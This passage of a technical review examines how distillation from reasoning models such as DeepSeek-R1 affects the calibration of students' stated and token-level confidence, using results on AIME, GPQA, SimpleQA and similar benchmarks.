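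The effect of fine-tuning on confidence also depends on the task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence ranks answers using the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 when the ranking is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Ordinary SFT raised this ratio for average token probability from 0.09 to 0.37 on English–Afrikaans translation and from 0.06 to 0.35 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. On GSM8K, a maths test, the ratio stayed near zero, at 0.02 after training. The weak result for completed maths traces may not carry over to other kinds of text.

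Even within maths, the SFT result does not hold for some distilled students. Fu and colleagues tested R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1. They ranked traces by average score over the last 2,048 tokens, kept the top 10%, and weighted each vote by its confidence. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) did the same with fewer traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

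| Student | Votes before and after filtering | Benchmark | Majority vote | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model of Li and colleagues | 256, 26 | AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| | | AMC 2023 | 87.5% | 74.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 128, 13 | MATH | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| | | MMLU (science and maths) | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 512, 51 | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| | | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |

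Liu and colleagues attribute their losses to the small number of remaining votes. That could also partly explain the SFT model's result, but the RL model in the same study gained accuracy with 26 votes. Focusing on the end of the trace doesn't explain the difference either, since doing so didn't change the SFT model's result. Other possible explanations include the amount of distillation data and the strength of the student. A single trace from R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is right 76.9% of the time on AIME 2025, about five times as often as the SFT model's. Whatever the cause, training on a teacher's traces does not always make confidence useless for choosing among completed traces.

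Liu and colleagues also found that 64-token windows near the end of a trace separated right traces from wrong ones better than earlier windows did. A small neural network given only the last 2,048 scores, not the text, separated them better than a plain average. It raised the final vote's accuracy only slightly, for example from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH. On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning with plausible wrong options, even this network did only modestly better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, though it did much better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

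The rise in confidence towards the end of a trace may be informative in itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found that confidence rises more from start to finish in right traces than in wrong ones. They attribute this to GRPO. In their account, right traces for a problem may take many routes but all end in the same answer, so the reward strengthens the ending most, while wrong traces end in many different answers. That fits the RL model of Li and colleagues. But one of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested is DeepSeek-R1-8B, apparently the same distilled student that Fu and colleagues used. A vote that used the rise improved this student's average on four competitions from 84.2% to 90.8%, or 8 more problems out of 120. If the pattern comes from GRPO, the student must have acquired it by imitating a teacher trained that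 way.

### Measurements of calibration error

Distilled models look worse on the few measurements that use probabilities and so can report ECE. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) let models reason about 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added the words "So, the answer is", and recorded the probability of the chosen option relative to the others.

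| Student | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.627 | 0.334 | 0.502 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.759 | 0.198 | 0.604 |

Both students were overconfident throughout, so their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE, or about 0.96 for each. The newer student's lower ECE therefore comes from its higher accuracy. For the older student, the probability it assigned to its answer identified errors no better than guessing. This would be expected if the model copies its answer from the trace with near-certainty.

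The results don't show that distillation caused the overconfidence, because Ozaki and colleagues did not test the students' starting models. Their larger instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, can't serve as the baseline instead, because it scored only 27% on questions with four or five options, which suggests a problem with the answer format.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) converted token log-probabilities to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that ECE rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. Average confidence barely changed, so the rise reflects lower accuracy at the later steps. Accuracy may be lower there simply because harder questions need more steps. The level of ECE also depends on the conversion, which put most scores above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right.

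On-policy distillation can make a model more confident while lowering its ECE. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the method in which the teacher has extra information, such as a worked solution. One version raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions from 0.897 to 0.972 and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486 because accuracy rose more than confidence. They argue that a teacher with the solution is rightly near-certain, but that the student learns this certainty without the evidence for it. When they replaced the stated confidence in training with the student's own success rate, the student's average confidence fell to 0.382, below its accuracy.

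Li and colleagues' on-policy teacher wasn't given a solution, so this mechanism can't explain why their model's wrong traces became more confident near the end. It is also unclear whether training on the student's own text helps the student match the teacher's calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of models that act over many steps, found no study that tests this.

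Different measures of confidence can also move in opposite directions in the same model. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually raised the ECE of the answer's token probability, in one case from 0.047 to 0.200, but lowered the ECE of agreement confidence in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison tested the effect of writing a trace rather than training on one, but a model that learns to write traces for every question would go through the same change.

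Stated confidence may improve relative to answer-token probability for a similar reason. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), answer-token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in every test of non-reasoning models, but stated confidence did better in four of seven tests of reasoning models. The paper's explanation is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the trace, so the probability of one answer token reflects little of it.

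## Whether better calibration holds on hard and factual questions

The likelihood argument gives reason to expect calibration only on questions that resemble the training data, and DeepSeek's students trained mostly on maths and code. The selection argument implies that overconfidence will be worst on the questions a model usually fails, because a correctness filter removes most of those from training. Hard and factual questions therefore test both arguments. Zeng and colleagues used both kinds of question and found that their distilled students had lower ECE than instruction-tuned models on reasoning tests but higher ECE on factual ones. Yoon and colleagues compared the same pair of 32-billion-parameter models and found that the student had lower ECE on factual questions too.

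### Six benchmarks and three kinds of training

Zeng and colleagues compared three models at each of two sizes, 14 and 32 billion parameters: an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, DeepSeek's distilled student, and a version of that student that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. This third model was DeepCoder-14B, trained on coding problems, at the smaller size and Skywork-OR1-32B, trained on maths, at the larger. The difference between the student and the third model therefore shows the effect of reinforcement learning. The difference between the instruction-tuned model and the student is harder to interpret, because these students started from pretrained base models rather than instruction-tuned ones.

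Four of the benchmarks test reasoning: 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA, and 150 logic puzzles from LiveBench. The other two test factual knowledge. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, chosen because GPT-4 got each one wrong at least once. FreshQA covers facts that may have changed recently, and some of its questions rest on a false premise. The main prompt was an instruction to reason step by step, then give a "best guess" and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

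In each cell below, the instruction-tuned model's score comes first and the student's second. The fourth column gives the ECE the instruction-tuned model would have had with its own confidence and the student's accuracy.

| Size and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | ECE from accuracy alone | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, AIME | 9.67% / 65.7% | 0.752 / 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.695 / 0.813 |
| 32B, GPQA-Diamond | 39.4% / 62.6% | 0.411 / 0.217 | 0.179 | 0.603 / 0.798 |
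| 32B, SuperGPQA | 31.2% / 48.1% | 0.446 / 0.352 | 0.277 | 0.644 / 0.659 |
| 32B, LiveBench | 42.7% / 73.3% | 0.472 / 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.556 / 0.777 |
| 14B, AIME | 11.3% / 46.7% | 0.760 / 0.342 | 0.406 | 0.670 / 0.847 |
| 14B, GPQA-Diamond | 35.8% / 54.0% | 0.469 / 0.244 | 0.287 | 0.637 / 0.737 |
| 14B, SuperGPQA | 29.3% / 40.7% | 0.514 / 0.386 | 0.400 | 0.597 / 0.633 |
| 14B, LiveBench | 38.0% / 58.7% | 0.540 / 0.265 | 0.333 | 0.489 / 0.766 |

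The fourth column assumes that the model is overconfident at every confidence level, so that its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Under this assumption, the larger instruction-tuned model's average confidence on AIME was 0.097 + 0.752 = 0.849. If it had kept that confidence but matched the student's accuracy of 65.7%, its ECE would have been 0.849 − 0.657 = 0.192. The student's ECE was 0.240, so higher accuracy alone could account for slightly more than the whole fall from 0.752. Under the same assumption, the student's average confidence was about 0.90, slightly higher than the instruction-tuned model's.

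Higher accuracy could also explain the whole fall in ECE on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA at this size, and nearly all of it on LiveBench. At 14 billion parameters, it could explain 75% to 89% of the fall, and the rest came from lower average confidence. The large drops in ECE are therefore weak evidence that the students became more cautious.

The AUROC scores are better evidence of improvement. They rose in all eight comparisons, and the rise on GPQA-Diamond at 32 billion parameters, from 0.603 to 0.798, is several times what chance would produce with 198 questions. The 0.015 rise on SuperGPQA at that size is small enough to be noise. On most of these reasoning tests, low stated confidence from the student was a better sign of a wrong answer than low stated confidence from the instruction-tuned model.

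Reinforcement learning improved stated confidence further. It lowered ECE in all eight comparisons with the student and raised AUROC in six. On AIME, Skywork-OR1-32B had a lower ECE than the student it came from (0.183 against 0.240) even though it solved fewer problems (51.3% against 65.7%), so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. The result also goes against the expectation that a right-or-wrong reward makes calibration worse, at least for confidence stated in words.

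The size of the student's lead depends heavily on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second round, after the model had answered, the larger instruction-tuned model's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289 and the student's fell from 0.240 to 0.193, so the student's lead shrank from 0.512 to 0.096. On SuperGPQA it shrank from 0.094 to 0.012. The student still had the lower ECE in all 24 combinations of model size, reasoning benchmark and prompt.

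### Factual questions

On the two factual benchmarks the order reversed. The instruction-tuned model's score again comes first.

| Size and benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, SimpleQA | 5.32% / 7.28% | 0.623 / 0.702 | 0.615 / 0.611 |
| 32B, FreshQA | 35.2% / 36.3% | 0.438 / 0.483 | 0.732 / 0.769 |
| 14B, SimpleQA | 6.04% / 5.69% | 0.625 / 0.719 | 0.622 / 0.613 |
| 14B, FreshQA | 38.3% / 32.2% | 0.436 / 0.523 | 0.726 / 0.754 |

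The student had the higher expected calibration error (ECE) with all three prompts, at both model sizes and on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reversed most of this increase at 32 billion parameters, lowering ECE to 0.624 on SimpleQA and 0.442 on FreshQA, but reversed little of it at 14 billion.

AUROC barely changed on SimpleQA and rose slightly on FreshQA, so the students' confidence was too high but ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as before. Even so, lowering every confidence by the same amount would not fix the overconfidence on every benchmark. The larger student was overconfident by about 24 points on AIME and 70 points on SimpleQA, so a reduction that corrected AIME would leave it overconfident by roughly 46 points on SimpleQA.

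Accuracy hardly moved because the training taught few new facts. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared five distilled models with their starting models on SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. Average accuracy across the two tests fell for all five. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 7.4% on SimpleQA and 63.0% on TriviaQA, while its pretrained base model scored 9.7% and 64.1%. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared R1's smaller students with instruction-tuned models and found that the students gave more untruthful answers on three other benchmarks. In a manual check of 200 samples from one of them, most errors came from wrong reasoning steps.

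The students also stopped declining questions. Zeng and colleagues counted the responses on SimpleQA and FreshQA that made no attempt at an answer:

| Size | Instruction-tuned | Distilled student | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

A student that starts from a pretrained base model might never have learned to decline questions, so Zeng and colleagues also tested two students that started from instruction-tuned models. OpenThinker2-32B declined 43 questions, compared with 2,492 for the instruction-tuned model it started from. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student declined 78, compared with 1,107 for its starting model. Fine-tuning on traces therefore largely removed a behavior that these models already had. The correctness filter is probably not needed for this effect, because OpenThinker2's training data mixed verified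 and unverified traces, and traces with wrong answers also end in a definite answer.

The student answered at least 2,416 questions that the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model had declined, and it got only 3.7% of them right, compared with 17.5% of the questions that both answered. The lost refusals had therefore been well placed, since answering these questions added about 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. The student's ECE on them was 0.717, so its average confidence was about 75%.

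The prompt asked for a best guess with a confidence, so the student was right to guess, though its stated confidence of 75% was too high. The instruction-tuned model's refusals were useful but didn't follow the prompt. A guess with a stated confidence of 5% would have followed it and been just as informative to the user.

### Why two studies of the same models disagree

Yoon and colleagues reported that the student's ECE was lower than the instruction-tuned model's by 0.087 on TriviaQA and by 0.102 on NonambigQA. Zeng and colleagues found that the student's ECE was higher by 0.079 on SimpleQA and by 0.045 on FreshQA. The two groups used questions of different difficulty, asked for confidence in different ways, and scored different sets of answers.

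Difficulty clearly affects the size of the error. The student gets about 73% of TriviaQA right and 7% of SimpleQA. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, it seldom stated a confidence below 55%, and a model with 7% accuracy that never went below that level would have an ECE of at least 0.48. But this applies to any model that avoids low confidences, including the instruction-tuned one, so it doesn't explain why the two switched order. The student's lead was also slightly larger on the harder of the two easy datasets, NonambigQA, where the student got only 49% right.

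The prompt explains more. The main results of Yoon and colleagues come from the ten confidence classes, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a number. With the plain-number results from both studies, the student's lead shrinks and then reverses as the questions get harder:

| Questions | Study | Student's accuracy | Student's ECE minus instruction-tuned model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 72% | −0.011 |
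| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 48% | +0.006 |
| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 36% | +0.045 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 7% | +0.079 |

So both explanations seem to contribute. The student was better calibrated than the other model when theyic chose from ten confidence classes, but not when they gave plain numbers, and with plain numbers it compared worse as the questions got harder. However, this trend rests on only four data points from two studies, whose set-ups also differ in other ways. For example, Zeng and colleagues' prompt contains a sample response with a confidence of 80%, and both models' average confidence on factual questions was close to that. Running the ten-class prompt on SimpleQA would show how much of the conflict comes from wording.

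The last difference is in which questions were scored. Zeng and colleagues computed ECE only on attempted questions, so the instruction-tuned model's score left out about 2,400 questions that it did not attempt and that the student mostly got wrong. To check this, they compared the models on the questions both had attempted. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy was almost identical (17.4% for the instruction-tuned model and 17.5% for the student), but the student's ECE was 0.640 against 0.591, because it was about five points more confident. At 14 billion parameters, the student's ECE was 0.692 against 0.598, and only 0.02 of that gap came from its lower accuracy.

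Differences in which questions the models answered still inflate the headline figures. The extra questions made up about half of those the larger student answered, so its ECE over all the questions it attempted on the two benchmarks was about 0.68. This leaves a gap of 0.09 with the instruction-tuned model, and somewhat less than half of that gap disappears when both models are compared on the same questions.

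The answer may also differ for other kinds of confidence. Yao and colleagues measured agreement confidence on TriviaQA, with ten samples per question, and found that the 14-billion-parameter student was slightly worse calibrated than its pretrained base model, with an ECE of 0.127, which is 0.015 higher. Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated on the same dataset, though they tested the larger student and compared it with an instruction-tuned model.

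### Difficulty and subject matter

Ranking the benchmarks by the larger student's accuracy suggests a simpler pattern than distilled models being well calibrated on reasoning and badly calibrated on facts. The last column again estimates average confidence by adding accuracy and ECE.

| Benchmark | Student's accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.702 | 0.77 |
| FreshQA | 36% | 0.483 | 0.85 |
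| SuperGPQA | 48% | 0.352 | 0.83 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63% | 0.217 | 0.84 |
| AIME | 66% | 0.240 | 0.90 |
| LiveBench | 73% | 0.152 | 0.89 |

Across benchmarks, the student's accuracy varies by 66 points but its average confidence by only 12, so its ECE depends mostly on how many questions it gets right, not on their subject. The instruction-tuned model was no better calibrated on hard maths than on hard trivia, with an ECE of 0.752 on AIME and 0.623 on SimpleQA. Training on traces made AIME much easier for the student but left SimpleQA as hard as before, which is enough to produce the split in calibration between reasoning and factual questions.

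The results of Yoon and colleagues fit this reading. On NonambigQA, which tests factual knowledge, the student got 49% right with an ECE of 0.195. Both figures fall between its results on the two parts of SuperGPQA, a reasoning test, where it got 40% right with an ECE of 0.245 and 59% right with an ECE of 0.115. At similar accuracy, then, its calibration was no worse on factual questions than on reasoning questions. These questions were all of moderate difficulty, and the type of question could matter more when questions are very easy or very hard. For instance, a long trace can expose an error in a proof but can't confirm a date the model never learned.

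Models with other training show the same insensitivity. Wang and colleagues tested a model trained with RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23.0 points on MinervaMath, a hard maths set, by 29.1 points on LiveBench reasoning, and by 52.4 points on the factual questions of NQOpen. Adding their fine-tuning stage, CalibSFT, lowered ECE on all three, but ECE on NQOpen was still 0.31. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.178 on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another, so a single calibration figure can't describe factual questions in general.

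A cleaner test would sort questions of one type by difficulty. Zeng and colleagues drew 500 easy, 500 medium and 500 hard questions from SuperGPQA but published only the pooled result. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) used LifeEval, a test with four difficulty levels, and concluded that stated confidence changed too little with difficulty. Across the study, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. The five were R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet, all far larger than the student models discussed here.

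*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) gives more favourable evidence for long reasoning. It tested models on tasks where they should find all of several valid solutions. As the tasks became more complex, models with short reasoning stayed confident while finding a smaller share of the solutions, whereas models with long reasoning became less confident.

### Trace length as a sign of difficulty

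Distilled models write longer traces on questions that are hard for them, so trace length is a rough measure of difficulty. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH500 responses from the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 91.1% in the third-shortest group, then dropped to 51.1% in the ninth and 24.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which routinely writes long traces, still got 84.4% right in its longest group.

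Some of that drop occurs because hard problems need more steps. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controlled for this by comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem, using ten traces for each of 150 maths problems. Wrong traces were still longer, by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter one, so longer traces are associated with wrong answers even on the same problem.

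On the two science benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues found that the students' accuracy and stated confidence both fell as traces grew longer. ECE stayed roughly level up to 10,000 tokens, which means that confidence fell about as fast as accuracy. Beyond that length, ECE rose modestly for the smaller models, so their confidence no longer fell as fast as their accuracy on the questions they found hardest.

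The length of a reasoning trace can also serve as a confidence score, with shorter traces counting as more confident. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten datasets with four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Qwen2.5. Two of them, OpenThinker2 and iw-SFT, were fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned model used as the baseline, so the comparison shows the effect of the training. Length was a poor signal before training, but afterwards its average AUROC was within two or three points of that of stated confidence. Adding the two signals, each scaled to the same spread, gave the best result in 110 of 120 cases. At any given stated confidence, answers with longer traces were less often right, so length contains some information about likely errors that the fine-tuned models' stated confidence leaves out.

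Devic and colleagues also found that the average AUROC of stated confidence was higher after training in all but one reasoning model. For three of the models that improved (OpenThinker2, iw-SFT and the smaller Nemotron-7B), the baseline is the model that training actually started from, so their results are stronger evidence for the optimistic view than those of DeepSeek's students. The exception, OpenThinker3-7B, learned from traces whose answers were not filtered. This is the opposite of what the selection argument would predict, though one model is weak evidence.

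Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that reasoning training creates the length signal. He switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged, and found that length predicted correctness equally well in both modes on open-ended maths. The strongest result in his study, an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, came from a model with no reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions he reproduced the earlier figures. He attributes the difference to answer format, since open-ended solutions run longer when they go wrong, with or without reasoning training. Most of the ten datasets that Devic and colleagues used contain multiple-choice or short factual questions, so both results can be right.

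### Whether more reasoning makes a model overconfident

If long traces are associated with wrong answers, letting a model reason longer might only make it more confident in its mistakes. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. These models show what happens to stated confidence in stronger reasoning models, though none of them is a distilled student. The five benchmarks ranged from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, on which every model was more than 90% accurate, to SimpleQA, on which every model was less than 40% accurate.

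The models often stated confidences above 85% even when they were wrong. As a result, ECE closely tracked accuracy across benchmarks, rising as accuracy fell. If a model had the same confidence on every benchmark, the correlation between ECE and accuracy would be exactly −1. Gemini's correlation was −1, o3-mini's and R1's were close to −1, and Claude's was −0.69. Each correlation is based on only five benchmarks, but the pattern matches the one in the 32-billion-parameter student.

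Mei and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini, the two models that allowed it. The effect depended on whether the extra reasoning helped:

- On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points, average confidence still rose by about five points, and accuracy simply rose faster.
- On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, neither score changed much.
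- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

Mei and colleagues separately examined the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, which is too broad, since average ECE over all five benchmarks improved. The results do support the narrower claim that more reasoning raises confidence whether or not the model finds the answer, which worsens calibration on questions it can't solve by reasoning.

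*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets can raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy on questions designed to trap them. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how confident experts were in published scientific statements. On climate statements, it overestimated the experts' confidence by 6 points with no reasoning and by 21.3 points with a budget of 384 tokens. This result is less directly relevant because the model was judging the experts' certainty, not its own certainty in an answer.

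Yoon and colleagues found the opposite for the distilled student, whose calibration improved as the trace went on. They used questions that the student got right about half the time or more, so its doubts and checks could help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. There is much less opportunity for this on SimpleQA.

A model might do better if it examined a finished trace instead of extending it. Mei and colleagues call this introspection. In a fresh session, the model receives the question, the earlier trace and the answer, and gives a new confidence without changing the answer. They tried a neutral prompt, a prompt to find flaws, and the flaw-finding prompt with the earlier confidence hidden. In one example, a model had answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961, but the correct year was 1969. When asked to find flaws, it flagged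 the trace's reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

The neutral request slightly raised average ECE across the three harder benchmarks, while both requests for flaws lowered it, with the largest drop on SimpleQA. Calibration improved for R1 and o3-mini, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

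Zeng and colleagues used a second-round prompt that resembles the neutral request, and it had a similar effect on the 32-billion-parameter student. ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.189 on GPQA-Diamond but rose from 0.702 to 0.725 on SimpleQA. Neither study included a prompt for a distilled student to look for flaws in its own trace.

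## How students compare with their teachers and their starting models

Most of the evidence suggests that a student doesn't pick up its teacher's calibration, even though it learns to reason by imitating the teacher's traces. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student solves nearly as many AIME problems as R1 but is more overconfident about its answers. Comparisons with the starting model are harder to interpret because most studies use an instruction-tuned baseline, and instruction tuning usually makes a model overconfident before it is trained on any traces.

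### DeepSeek-R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student

Zeng and colleagues tested R1 on the same six benchmarks as its students. Each cell below lists R1's score first, then the student's. The fourth column estimates what the student's ECE would be if it had R1's average confidence but its own accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Student's ECE with R1's confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
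| AIME | 68.0% / 65.7% | 0.136 / 0.240 | 0.159 | 0.942 / 0.813 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.7% / 62.6% | 0.082 / 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.793 / 0.798 |
| SuperGPQA | 60.3% / 48.1% | 0.160 / 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.657 / 0.659 |
| LiveBench | 89.3% / 73.3% | 0.081 / 0.152 | 0.241 | 0.908 / 0.777 |
| SimpleQA | 29.7% / 7.28% | 0.324 / 0.702 | 0.548 | 0.705 / 0.611 |
| FreshQA | 53.5% / 36.3% | 0.299 / 0.483 | 0.471 | 0.767 / 0.769 |

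Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, puts R1's average confidence on AIME at about 0.816. The student's ECE there is 0.240 rather than the estimated 0.159, so the student is about eight points more confident than R1, though slightly less accurate. The student's ECE is above the estimate on five of the six benchmarks. The exception is LiveBench, where R1 gets 89.3% right and may be underconfident, which would make the estimate too high.

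On SimpleQA, R1 answers four times as many questions correctly as the student does, which accounts for about 0.22 of the 0.38 difference in their ECE. The rest comes from the student's higher confidence, which averages about 0.77, compared with 0.62 for R1.

The AIME result alone is weak evidence because it covers only 60 problems. Zeng and colleagues ran each problem five times, which reduces sampling noise, but the standard error of each model's accuracy is still about six points. The models rank in the same order on the much larger SuperGPQA and SimpleQA tests, and R1 had the lower ECE with all three prompts on all six benchmarks. The size of the gap depends on the prompt, however. When the models stated their confidence in a second round, the AIME gap shrank from 0.104 to 0.026.

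On GPQA-Diamond, SuperGPQA and FreshQA, the student's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as R1's does, and its main fault is overconfidence. On the other three benchmarks, the student's AUROC, which measures this separation, is 0.09 to 0.13 lower than R1's.

R1's confidence also responds more to difficulty than the student's does. Zeng and colleagues split the factual questions by whether each model's instruction-tuned counterpart attempted or declined them. R1's accuracy was 23 points lower on the declined questions than on the attempted ones, and its estimated confidence was 18 points lower. For the student, the gaps were 14 and 6 points. The comparison is rough because the two counterparts declined different questions. On the science benchmarks, R1's confidence also dropped more steeply than the student's as traces grew longer.

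### Size and later training

DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that R1's better calibration does not come from its size, 671 billion parameters, which is about 20 times the student's. DeepSeek-V3 is an instruction-tuned model of the same size as R1, but its ECE was far higher, at 0.570 on AIME and 0.515 on SimpleQA. Its average confidence on SimpleQA, estimated as before, was at least 0.73, closer to the student's than to R1's. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that pretrained models answering directly were well calibrated whatever their size, even below one billion parameters, though this was for confidence measured by agreement, which is a different kind of confidence.

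R1's reinforcement learning after its own fine-tuning is a more likely cause. Further reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter student closed about half of its ECE gap with R1 on AIME and about a fifth on SimpleQA. The checkpoint that wrote the reasoning traces predates R1's later training, so it may not have been well calibrated yet. Alternatively, it may have been well calibrated, and its calibration may not have transferred to the student.

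### What a student can copy

A student can inherit a teacher's confidence if the training data contain it. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answer probabilities instead of its traces, using AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The teacher averaged 74.5% confidence at 44.7% accuracy, so it was overconfident by about 30 percentage points. Its student averaged 48% confidence at 26.6% accuracy and was overconfident by about 21 points.

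The paper then replaced the teacher's probabilities with those of a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations. This classifier was well calibrated, with 52% confidence at 50.3% accuracy. The student trained on its probabilities was overconfident by only 6 points.

Stated confidence transfers in a similar way. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained three copies of Qwen3-14B on the same filtered samples and changed only the confidence attached to each answer. The confidence labels were a classifier's estimates for the first copy, the share of samples that agreed for the second, and the model's own stated confidence for the third. The classifier was like the one described above. Each copy's confidence followed its labels, including on questions outside the training domain. The third copy stayed about as far from the classifier's estimates as the model had been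 before training.

Ordinary reasoning traces contain much less of this information. They are written to solve a problem, so they seldom end with a stated confidence, and filtering for correctness removes the evidence of how often the teacher failed. Suppose a teacher solves a question in 60% of its attempts. A student that minimizes its loss on enough unfiltered traces would give the right answer with probability 0.6. After filtering, every trace has the right answer, so the loss-minimizing probability is 1. A student could therefore learn the teacher's agreement confidence from unfiltered traces but not from filtered ones.

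Even a student that copied its teacher's confidence perfectly could be miscalibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls this problem the calibration-transfer gap, defined as the worst-case error of a confidence estimator calibrated on the teacher's text and applied to the student's. The gap can grow because the student's small mistakes accumulate over many steps and lead to situations that are rare in the teacher's text. The student also fails where the teacher would recover, so an estimate based on the teacher is too optimistic. The analysis concerns models that act over many steps, but a long reasoning trace raises the same problem.

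Zhang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation in which only the teacher sees extra information. They tested two models on two tasks with two versions of the method. The student's average stated confidence rose in all eight cases, although the smallest rise was from 0.971 to 0.973. Accuracy rose by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in every case.

### Whether the wording matches the internal confidence

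People who read a trace judge a model's confidence partly from its wording. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured whether that wording matches the model's internal confidence, a property they call faithfulness. For each step *s* of a trace, they compare decisiveness $D(s)$, which is how assertive the wording is, with an estimate of internal confidence $C(s)$. Both run from 0 to 1, and

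$$F(s) = 1 - |D(s) - C(s)|$$

A step worded "the answer is probably 12" might have a decisiveness of 0.7. If the internal confidence is 0.9, the step's faithfulness is 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the decisiveness of each step. To score a whole dataset, Gani and colleagues average over steps and then over traces, weighting the traces so that the most common confidence levels don't dominate.

They estimated internal confidence in three ways:

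- **Token probabilities.** They used the score of Fu and colleagues with the five most likely tokens, divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1.
- **Hidden states.** They averaged the probabilities of the tokens in a step, using the model's internal activations to select those related to the previous step. The result $q_i$ is then blended with the confidence of earlier steps, as $p_i = 0.4\,q_i + 0.6\,p_{i-1}$.
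- **Resampling.** They restarted the model from the same partial trace ten times and had a small model judge how many continuations were consistent with the original step. They did this for up to 20 steps per trace.

These scores don't measure accuracy, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer and states it firmly can score as perfectly faithful. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the student of the later R1, got 62.8% of AIME problems right but only 6.3% of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its faithfulness, measured by token probabilities, was almost the same on both, at 0.788 and 0.785.

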